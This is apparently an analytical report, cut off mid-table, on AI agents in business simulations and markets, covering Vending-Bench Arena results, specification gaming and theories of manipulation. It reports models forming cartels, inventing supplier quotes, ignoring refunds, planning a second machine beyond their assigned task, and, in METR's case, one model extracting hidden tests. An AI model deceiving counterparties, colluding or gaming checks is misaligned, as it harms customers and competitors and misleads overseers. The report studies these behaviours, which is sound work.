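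Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deception and power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, but the model still joined cartels and enforced them. After agreeing to join one cartel, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned a competitor that had cut prices that the others had "far deeper reserves" for a price war.

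The next three rounds went as follows:

| Arena round, 2026 | Games | Final balances | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
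| September | 4 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

The GPT models are OpenAI's, Kimi is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Grok is xAI's.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports on other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. The share of its emails that were attempts to coordinate was also more than twice as high, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

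In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel. According to Inc. Russia, Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

We can estimate what such a message is worth. Suppose 30 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20. If its rivals would have charged $1.80 without the agreement, Sol's best price would have been $1.79, which earns $8.70. The message is therefore worth $10.50 a day until the rivals react, entirely because it led them to charge $2.15 instead of $1.80.

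In the most widely reported result from this round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts depend partly on how many truces each model made. They are weak evidence of harm to customers, who usually pay less when a cartel breaks down, and better evidence that a rival shouldn't have trusted Opus 5.

Opus 5 also began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and tried to use this to control their retail prices. It offered discounts only to competitors that charged the prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against any that refused. It also planned to install a second machine, though its job was to run one. The limit on its subject matter existed only as a sentence in its prompt and evidently did not prevent either plan.

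### Invented quotes

Most of the outright lies that Andon Labs describes were told to suppliers, and many come from single-agent runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule matters because models often misremember prices.

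By this standard, all three models lied. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the $1.00. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler whose price was $2.55 to match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that it was already getting $2.45.

These lies resemble spoofing. A spoof order makes other traders overestimate demand, and an invented quote makes a supplier think it will lose the sale unless it charges less. In both cases, the deceiver profits from the response of a person or program that has misjudged the situation. The lies are less like cartels, because a cartel that is proposed openly and that everyone keeps to changes rivals' prices without deceiving them.

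The soda case also comes closer than most to showing that the lie itself was profitable. Opus 5.5 asked one supplier for a discounted price and was refused, then got that price from another supplier after presenting it as a competitor's. But the second supplier might have agreed to a plain request. A proper test would copy the simulation just before the email, then send the same supplier the invented quote in one copy and only the request in the other.

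### Whether the task requires any of this

One successful model that doesn't lie is enough to show that the task doesn't require lying, so the reports of honest winners matter.

In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman has an obvious interest in the result, but he was citing Andon Labs, whose later posts support his claim that the tactics were clean. Andon Labs says that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real, and that it had used earlier GPT models as its example of scoring well without misconduct. In the June games, GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which had started them all.

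The single-agent results are an even clearer example. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance of any model, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Lying to suppliers could count as necessary only if an owner demanded more than the best result so far. Astra presumably still negotiated, since getting good prices from suppliers is one of the things that separate the best models from the rest. The task may well require that ordinary kind of influence.

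GPT-5.6 Sol's win over Opus 5 is weaker evidence. Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it, so it hardly competed cleanly. The gap of about $400 is also small. Opus 5 finished ahead in the single-agent test, but the two models' margins of error overlap there.

The July result suggests that ignoring refund requests earned Opus 5 very little. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers $8.54 across six Arena games, while Sol paid $655. If those are totals, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game compared with Sol, or around 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) because there was no clear penalty. It was probably right that this would save money.

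These results don't settle whether the task rewards deception, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but it also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged too much for Coke when customers almost always chose the cheapest option. Andon Labs found that it did considerably better when set to reason less. To find out how much profit a model loses by being honest, someone would have to run the same model with and without the ability to send false claims.

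### What the stated reasoning adds

In another solo run, Opus 5.5 invented a price list and presented it in an email as its previous distributor's prices. Its reasoning described working backward from its agreed prices, which it took to be about 1.2 times a benchmark. It planned to set "counter prices" at about 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 0.79 times the agreed prices. Every price in the email was between 0.78 and 0.80 times what the model had really paid.

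The numbers in the reasoning and the email agree to within about a percentage point, so Opus 5.5 very probably produced them the way the reasoning describes, and an honest mistake about past prices is very unlikely. But the reasoning alone would look innocent, because a buyer is free to make a counteroffer. We can see the lie only by comparing the reasoning with the email and the record of what the model paid.

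A model's stated refusal to fix prices is a poor guide to its later behavior. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "off the table" and called it unethical and illegal. Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic describes a similar shift in Opus 5. The model noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up products or setting price floors.

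Andon Labs concludes that models want to misbehave when training has rewarded it but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalize. The transcripts show that Fable 5 could produce a legal objection to a plan and then go ahead anyway, but not that a wish to think well of itself led it to excuse the plan. A model trained on human writing would produce excuses where people usually write them, even without such a wish.

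Other explanations drawn from the reasoning would be easier to test. Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions because it feared the consequences. In one case it skipped a deal because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it noticed the tool for reporting unfair behavior, decided that coordinating prices didn't break the rules, and went ahead. If fear of punishment was holding it back, it should form more cartels when the reporting tool is removed and fewer when the penalties are made explicit. If neither change made a difference, the stated reason would probably not be the real one.

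The same caution applies to encouraging passages. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in September and never took part. The match between its words and its conduct is good evidence of how it behaves in this game, but weaker evidence of why, since a model that suspected a test of its ethics might write the same thing.

### Simpler markets

The Arena changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which one leads to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a much simpler setting, similar to the one in which Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning. Two sellers run by GPT-4 set prices over many rounds and could not message each other. Each saw past prices and sales and left notes for itself.

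The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and harmless-looking differences in the prompt's wording affected how high those prices were. Both versions of the prompt asked for long-run profit, but prices were lower when the prompt also reminded sellers that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. The sellers often wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars, and further analysis indicated that this concern contributed to the high prices.

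Language models can end up with high prices without messages or an explicit agreement, but messages make collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues ran markets in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other. Collusion also differed between models and changed when the researchers added oversight or urgent demands from someone in authority.

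High prices between two language models, like those between two Q-learners, don't by themselves show why the sellers keep prices high. A seller might do so because it expects its rival to react, or because it learned from its training text that price wars are bad for business. The fixed-response test could distinguish these reasons if the researcher also told the model that its rival's price would not change.

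### The prompt, the simulation and the training text

Critics of the Arena point out that the models were doing what they were told. They quote one version of the prompt, which includes the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Someone given that instruction in a board game would bluff and betray without being a dishonest person.

The wording of the prompt probably matters. In the pricing experiments with GPT-4, smaller changes in wording moved prices, and TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. In the June games, GPT-5.5 had the same kind of goal as Fable 5 but refused the cartels that Fable 5 offered. Opus 5 formed cartels in every game, and two months later its successor formed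 none.

Anyone who raises this objection also partly concedes that a narrow objective does not limit how a model pursues it. If a model lies when its owner asks for profit and stops when the owner adds a rule against lying, the rule, rather than the objective, prevented the lying.

A more serious worry is that a model may lie only because it believes that nobody can be hurt, in which case its behavior in the Arena may not carry over to a real shop. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. This is a reason not to dismiss the results, though it gives no estimate of how often a model would lie to a real supplier. Inc. Russia notes that the researchers treat the benchmark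 more as a set of individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing models.

Comparing runs in which a model mentions the simulation with runs in which it doesn't would help a little, although a model can suspect it is in a simulation without writing that down. Andon Labs has instead begun giving agents real businesses. Notes on a talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), list a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. Several of the businesses listed there had made fewer than five sales and lost money. An agent with so few customers has had little chance to exploit anyone, so good conduct would be weak evidence that it would stay honest once lying became profitable.

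A last objection is that training text contains many stories about cartels, con artists and ruthless entrepreneurs, and a model told to run a business at a profit may just be imitating them. Fable 5's results fit this quite well. It started every cartel in the June games and came last, which isn't what we would expect from a model that had worked out when a cartel is profitable.

Imitation can't account for every result. The small model in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* learned to charge high prices only when later profit counted, so it was responding to the incentive. But researchers trained it on the task by reinforcement learning, and the Arena models received no such training during a game. An Arena in which cartels can't increase profit, for example because customers stop buying above a certain price, could help separate imitation from a response to the incentive. A model that was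 following the incentive should soon stop proposing cartels.

The language models' behavior in the Arena is good evidence that a profit goal can bring out harmful methods a system already knows, but much weaker evidence about whether the goal would lead a system to invent them. The models already had descriptions of price-fixing and false quotes, often along with the law against them. Byrd's learner, by contrast, put spoofing together from simpler actions that nobody had labeled as deceptive.

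## How these cases differ from specification gaming

AI safety researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats what the objective's author wanted. When the objective is a numerical reward, they also call it reward hacking. Learned spoofing and price-fixing resemble these cases in that somebody asked for profit and got it by means they may never have considered. But the usual fix for specification gaming is a better measure of what the author wants, and a firm that wants profit already has a good measure of profit.

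### A boat race and a software test

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of specification gaming. An agent learned by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean the agent had raced well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

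METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tests a model's ability by estimating its "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

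The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. To judge how capable the model was, it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

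Unexpected solutions are sometimes welcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, contrast a robot arm with the Go program AlphaGo. The researchers wanted the arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. AlphaGo's Move 37 also surprised human experts, but it helped win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say that no objective way exists to tell the good from the bad. The difference depends on whether the person who set the task wanted the result.

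### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let R₁ be a proxy, the reward that the program learns from, and let R₂ be the true reward, which represents what the author wants. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that a policy π can expect under each. The two rewards are hackable if the program has two policies available, π and π′, such that

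J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

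If the robot can act at random, even this proxy fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for programs that can choose among all policies, including random ones. If the true reward does not score all policies equally, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. They conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable if we treat it as a stand-in for broad human values.

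Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though a program learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. A program may also never exploit a hackable reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, which applies only to proxies that track the true reward reasonably well under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

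Classifying a spoofing program under either definition requires specifying the true reward. If the firm that owns the program wants only money, R₁ and R₂ are the same, so no hacking is possible. If the firm wants only honestly earned money, R₁ and R₂ differ, and switching from Byrd's hand-written honest policy to the hand-written spoofing policy raises profit but lowers the true reward.

### Reasons to treat market exploitation separately

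OpenAI valued the boat's points only as evidence that the agent could race, and they stopped being evidence of that when the agent scored them by circling in a lagoon. A trading firm wants the profit itself, and it can spend a dollar earned by spoofing like any other dollar, so the reward measured what the firm cared about.

The losses also fall on different people. OpenAI lost a useful benchmark and METR lost a reliable estimate, so each had a reason to fix the problem. When a program spoofs, other traders lose money and its owner gains. The owner may never find out how the program makes money, and has little reason to ask.

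This argument assumes that the program would also make a profit outside the simulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that a trading program may exploit its effect on prices "even when such behaviour is undesirable or unrealistic". If the simulated price formula is unrealistic, the program has exploited a flaw in the simulator, and a firm that uses it on a real exchange may lose money. That is ordinary specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' post describes a similar case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the formula is accurate, the firm makes money at somebody else's expense.

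The Q-learning sellers' profits are partly unrealistic, since prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers with new partners. An owner who judged such a program by its training profits would be disappointed. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite an earlier experiment in which high prices persisted across different settings when each seller could see only its own last price, so a different design might give the owner lasting profits.

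### Reasons to treat it as the same problem

Most firms would say they want lawful profit. On this view, the designer took obeying the law for granted and left it out of the reward, like crossing the finish line in the boat race, and the program exploited the omission.

The researchers describe their own results in roughly these terms. Byrd imagines a responsible developer who simply hopes the program will find a profitable strategy, and suggests thinking of every objective as carrying an implicit "without doing anything bad". Tsaknaki and colleagues connect learned manipulation to reward misspecification, in which the objective doesn't fully capture the behavior people want. They point out that a learner pursues the objective it has, without distinguishing desirable profits from those that may undermine market integrity.

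Ordinary specification gaming can also harm third parties, so such harm doesn't separate the two problems either. One of Skalse and colleagues' examples is universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings. This harms the applicants, who had no part in designing the ratings.

Asking whether a system succeeds through other people's responses does not distinguish these cases from specification gaming either. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person evaluating it. They also imagine a traffic system that nudges its users toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both systems would score well by changing what people believe or want, and both are standard examples of a badly specified objective.

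I think both arguments are right, but about different owners. If the owner would be appalled to learn how the program makes its money, the reward doesn't capture what the owner wants, just as the points didn't capture what OpenAI wanted. If the owner would be delighted, the reward does capture what the owner wants, and the program is thwarting someone else's objective, such as that of the legislature that banned spoofing or the exchange that wants its prices to be informative. The program could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the program alone whether it is gaming its objective.

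Even an honest owner may find "lawful profit" hard to define. Byrd notes that the US commodities regulator doesn't treat reckless trading as spoofing, so a program that spoofs without anyone intending it may not be breaking the current rules. An owner who still objects to the spoofing wants more than lawful profit.

### Four cases compared

| Case | Did it do well on its stated score? | Would an informed owner approve? | Who pays for it? | Does it work through others' responses? |
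|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, about 20% above human players | No | The researchers, who lose a useful test | No |
| Byrd's learned spoofing | Yes | An honest firm wouldn't; an unscrupulous one might | Traders who read the order book | Very probably |
| High prices between Q-learning sellers | Partly: profits were above the competitive level, but most sellers could have earned more | Probably, though the owner would want a better policy | Customers | Partly at most |
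| A language model that fixes prices | Sometimes | A law-abiding firm wouldn't | Customers | Yes |

The boat race is the only case where the owner would clearly object, and the person most harmed there is the one who set the objective.

The Q-learning sellers' behavior is almost the reverse of specification gaming. The boat did too well on its score, while these sellers usually did worse than they could have. Their owners still earned more than they would have at competitive prices, so the owners might see nothing wrong.

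*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion without reference to what owners want. Under its definition, sellers collude when they keep earning more than they would at the competitive level, and this leaves a third party worse off than at that level. This seems to me the better approach for pricing, because a cartel is still a problem when its members are pleased with it. The paper's remedy is less convincing. It accepts Calvano and colleagues' view that the sellers learn to punish undercutting, and proposes to detect and dismantle the punishment. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that high prices mostly don't depend on effective punishment, many of those prices could stay high after the punishment is gone.

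With language models, even the link between price-fixing and a high score is uncertain. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 said "My pricing coordination worked!" after forming its cartel in Andon Labs' simulated market. But Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in the June games and finished last.

The language models' behavior is also harder to blame entirely on an objective that left out the law. Byrd's trader could learn that spoofing was unwelcome only through its reward, and the reward left this out. The language models had learned about price-fixing law from their training text, and some cited it before fixing prices. We would expect a human manager told to maximize profit to assume that the law still applied.

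Owners would disagree about whether some of the models' tactics are acceptable. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. Some firms would forbid this, and others would consider it good business.

### Measuring profit better

Some programs do game a measure of profit. Suppose a program's reward values its shares at the last traded price. The program holds 1,000 shares that last traded at $10, and it buys one more for $11. It has overpaid by a dollar, but its measured wealth has risen by $1,000, even if nobody would buy the other shares at $11. The owner can fix this by counting only the money from completed sales.

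Byrd's trader already had a reward of this kind, and it learned to spoof anyway.

Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment supports the same point. They reversed the sign in the learner's reward so that purchases counted as a cost instead of income, which made the reward roughly match the cash that changes hands. The learner kept trading about as heavily and only reversed the direction of the manipulation. They show this version's trades but not its earnings, so we don't know whether it was as profitable.

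After the boat race, OpenAI proposed, among other remedies, having the agent imitate people and having people give feedback on its behavior. Either might work for trading, depending on the people. A supervisor who saw only the firm's accounts would reward the program most on the days when its spoofing was most successful.

Someone could object that an accurate measure of profit would include fines. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine, and finds that the investor spoofs less as the fine increases. Byrd's spoofing policy earned $48,110 a day more than the honest one. If a regulator catches the firm on one day in 20, each fine has to exceed about $960,000 to make honest trading more profitable. Fines can be much larger, and Byrd mentions a record settlement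 of $920 million in 2020.

Including the expected fine in the reward therefore helps, but only because lawmakers had already decided that the other traders' losses matter. If they hadn't, spoofing would still earn a higher reward, even with the most accurate accounts possible.

### Whose losses count

An owner could instead penalize the program directly for other people's losses. In Byrd's market, the effect of this penalty depends entirely on whose losses the owner counts.

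Trading in that market only moves money from one trader to another. If we multiply Byrd's average profits by the number of traders of each kind and add the results, the total is about zero under both the honest policy and the spoofing policy. Everyone else's combined loss therefore equals the program's profit. Charging the program 50 cents for each dollar the others lose overall would halve its reward under every policy, so spoofing would still beat honest trading. Charging a full dollar would reduce every policy's score to zero. That reward would be unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the program couldn't learn anything from it.

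The result changes if the charge covers only the ten traders that read the order book. They lost about $1.4 million a day more under the spoofing policy, so the honest policy scores higher once the program pays more than about 3.4 cents for each dollar they lose. But the thousand other traders together gained nearly the same amount from the spoofing, so an owner who cared only about those traders would want to encourage it.

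We therefore need a reason to count the book-reading traders' losses for more than the other traders' gains. Byrd suggests that the other traders gained because the book-reading traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. If so, we might have less sympathy for the book-reading traders. But this explanation doesn't fit Byrd's averages very well, because the ten book-reading traders together lost about $13,000 a day even under the honest policy. A better reason is that spoofing took their money by misleading them, which is a judgment about how the program should be allowed to make money and not just about who ends up with it.

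In a pricing market, counting the wrong losses could make things worse. In the earlier example with two sellers that each charge 6 and earn 36, a seller that cuts its price to 4.50 gains 4.50 in that round, while its rival loses 9. If the seller's program had to count the rival's loss in full, it would keep the price at 6, and customers would keep paying the higher price.

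## Whether manipulation needs intent

Nobody told Byrd's trading program to mislead other traders, and nothing in its table of estimates represented those traders' beliefs. If a person had made the same money with the same orders, most of us would call it manipulation. We may hesitate to say this of the program because the word seems to imply intent. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and laws differ on the question.

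### A manipulator who means it

Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Some philosophers say manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning. Others see it as trickery, which leaves the target with a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. A third group sees it as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging. Spoofing fits the trickery account best, because a planted bid gives other traders a false idea of demand.

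Many of these accounts include intent. Jason Hanna writes of the intentional use of nonrational means, and Massimo Renzo of intentionally interfering with people's efforts to act on their reasons. According to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), the manipulator in Noggle's own account also intentionally influences someone's attitudes.

Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator aim to get somebody to do something and be reckless about how. The manipulator doesn't have to think of this as manipulation, or even be aware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously mean to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that children can behave manipulatively before they are old enough to have complicated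 intentions.

Baron's account comes close to covering a program that learns to maximize profit. It seems easy to show that the program is reckless, since a reward that counts only profit gives no weight to how the program treats other traders. But as Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) point out in *Manipulative Machines*, a rock shows no concern for anyone either, and concern can be insufficient only in something that ought to have shown more.

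The aim is harder to establish. The program's objective is profit, and we are trying to find out whether it also aims to make other traders buy as a means to profit. A developer who trains a program on profit without asking how it will make any may be reckless, but never aimed to get another trader to do anything. So even if the program has something like that aim, neither has both the aim and the recklessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a way to close this gap by calling a program manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

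### Reading intent from behavior

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for a kind of intent that doesn't require a human mind. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- Incentives: the system would get more reward during training by changing people's behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
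- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

Carroll and colleagues include intent because a system may never act on an incentive, for example if it has too little data or training. Without intent, the term "manipulation" would also be too broad. If it covered any covert and harmful behavior that a system had an incentive for, a learner that did such a thing once, while trying actions at random, would count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues think it would have done so by accident. They also insist that attributing intent to a system has no bearing on its moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

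There is no agreed way to measure this kind of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts Hal Ashton's definition in its advice to European legislators. Under that definition, a system intends a result if it has other actions available, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

Byrd's learner had alternatives and benefited, but it may not have met the other two conditions. It could observe whether the market had moved since it placed an order, but not whether another trader had misjudged demand. Its table held estimates of future reward but no forecasts of what each action would cause. On a strict reading of Ashton's conditions, it didn't intend to mislead anyone, and it may not have intended to move the price either. As Carroll and colleagues say, such conditions are hard to check in learners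 of this kind because we can't readily access any model of the world inside them.

Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), test whether an agent intends an effect by considering whether it would act differently if the effect were already guaranteed. Someone who runs a tap to fill a kettle would leave the tap alone if the kettle were already full, so they intend to fill it. Guaranteeing the noise of the running water wouldn't change what they do, so the noise is only a side effect.

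In symbols, let π be the agent's policy and X_π the value that the variable X takes under it. Roughly, the agent intends its effect on X if there is another policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with X set to X_π]

The agent chose π, but it would do at least as well with π′ if the effect on X happened anyway. This test keeps the variable fixed and changes the agent's actions, while the definition of a control incentive by Everitt and colleagues keeps the actions fixed and changes the variable. We can call this kind of intent "functional intent", because we judge it by how a system's choices change when we remove an effect or make it happen whatever the system does.

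### A buy-heavy book for free

We can try this on spoofing with the earlier two-step example from the model of Cartea and colleagues. A market maker with two units to sell in a neutral book either posts two sell orders in a row or first posts a large bid to tilt the book. Posting the bid first is the better plan when α, the market maker's inventory aversion, is below about 4% of half the spread.

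Now suppose that the book will be buy-heavy in the second step whatever the market maker does. With the Apple figures, the two plans come out as follows:

| Plan, with the buy-heavy book guaranteed | Expected income, in half-spreads | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Large bid, then sell order | 0.341 | 8.87α |
| Sell order, then sell order | 0.320 | 6.70α |

When α is 2% of half the spread, the large bid in the ordinary market is worth 0.164 half-spreads after the penalty and plain selling is worth 0.120, so the market maker posts the bid. If the book is guaranteed to be buy-heavy, the bid is still worth 0.164, but plain selling is now worth 0.186. The market maker would then skip the bid and start selling at once, so it had been posting the bid to tilt the book.

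At 0.5%, the test seems to give the opposite result. Even with the tilt guaranteed, the market maker still bids, because the bid is worth 0.297 and plain selling 0.286. Holding stock costs it so little that it benefits when the bid is filled and it earns half the spread.

The market maker bids to earn half the spread, but it doesn't need a large bid for that. The model lets at most one unit of a large order fill, so if the tilt would happen whatever the market maker bids, a bid for one unit earns exactly as much as a large one. It bids for a large amount only because of the effect on other traders, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it intends to tilt the book at 0.5% as well as at 2%. An experimenter who checked only whether the market maker stopped bidding would miss this. Adding a tiny fee for order size would reveal it, because the market maker would then switch to the smaller bid.

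### Testing the program or its training

This calculation assumes a market maker that always picks the best plan for its current market, but a trained program may not adapt like that. If an experimenter gave Byrd's finished learner a buy-heavy order book, the learner couldn't detect the imbalance, because none of its seven yes-or-no inputs covers the volume of bids and asks. It would react only if the price had moved. If it kept posting bids, we therefore couldn't rule out that its earlier bids were meant to mislead.

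The experimenter could instead train a new copy of the learner in a market where other traders already overestimate demand. If that copy never learned to post waiting bids, that would be good evidence that the original learned to post them because of their effect on those traders. However, this tests the program and its training together. Carroll and colleagues discuss Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Byrd's learner meets that definition during training. Afterwards it is a fixed table, so its policy would stay the same even if its bids stopped affecting other traders.

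The combined test may be the useful one for a regulator, who wants to know why the firm's software posts these orders. It is less useful for predicting what a finished program will do in a new market, where the program may keep posting misleading bids that no longer earn anything.

### Indifference in place of intent

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. The method may still happen to reveal such reasons. On this view, a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating voters.

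Klenk also argues against making covertness part of the definition of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues are inclined to do. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She may see exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty and cancel the trip. If manipulation had to stay hidden, an attempt would no longer count as manipulation if the target happened to see through it. The dispute matters less for spoofing, because traders know that spoofers exist but don't know which bids are fake.

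In the original definition, the manipulator still has an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function so that the definition can cover software. For example, a video site's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching. It selects a video because the video will probably keep them watching, regardless of whether it gives them a reason to watch.

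Pepp and colleagues also define manipulation without reference to the manipulator's state of mind, but they worry about counting too many things as manipulative. In one example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, yet it seems wrong to say that it manipulates her. They therefore count an entity's behavior or feature as manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in the relevant way helps explain why it occurs. The mud's tendency to frighten Jane doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. A social network, by contrast, shows a particular advertisement because the user is likely to click on it.

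Both views still rely on purpose, but they place it in the explanation of the behavior rather than in the manipulator's mind. This brings them close to functional intent, though a program can meet the condition that Pepp and colleagues set without having functional intent. Suppose a spoofing program's owner has stopped training it, and the traders who read the order book have left the market. The program still posts its bids because they used to mislead people, which satisfies the condition. But it no longer gains anything by posting them, and it would behave the same way if the old effect came about without them.

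### Five cases

The three positions agree about some of the cases in this report and disagree about others.

| Case | A manipulator must mean it | Functional intent is enough | Indifference or the right explanation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner places and cancels a large order at random | No | No | No |
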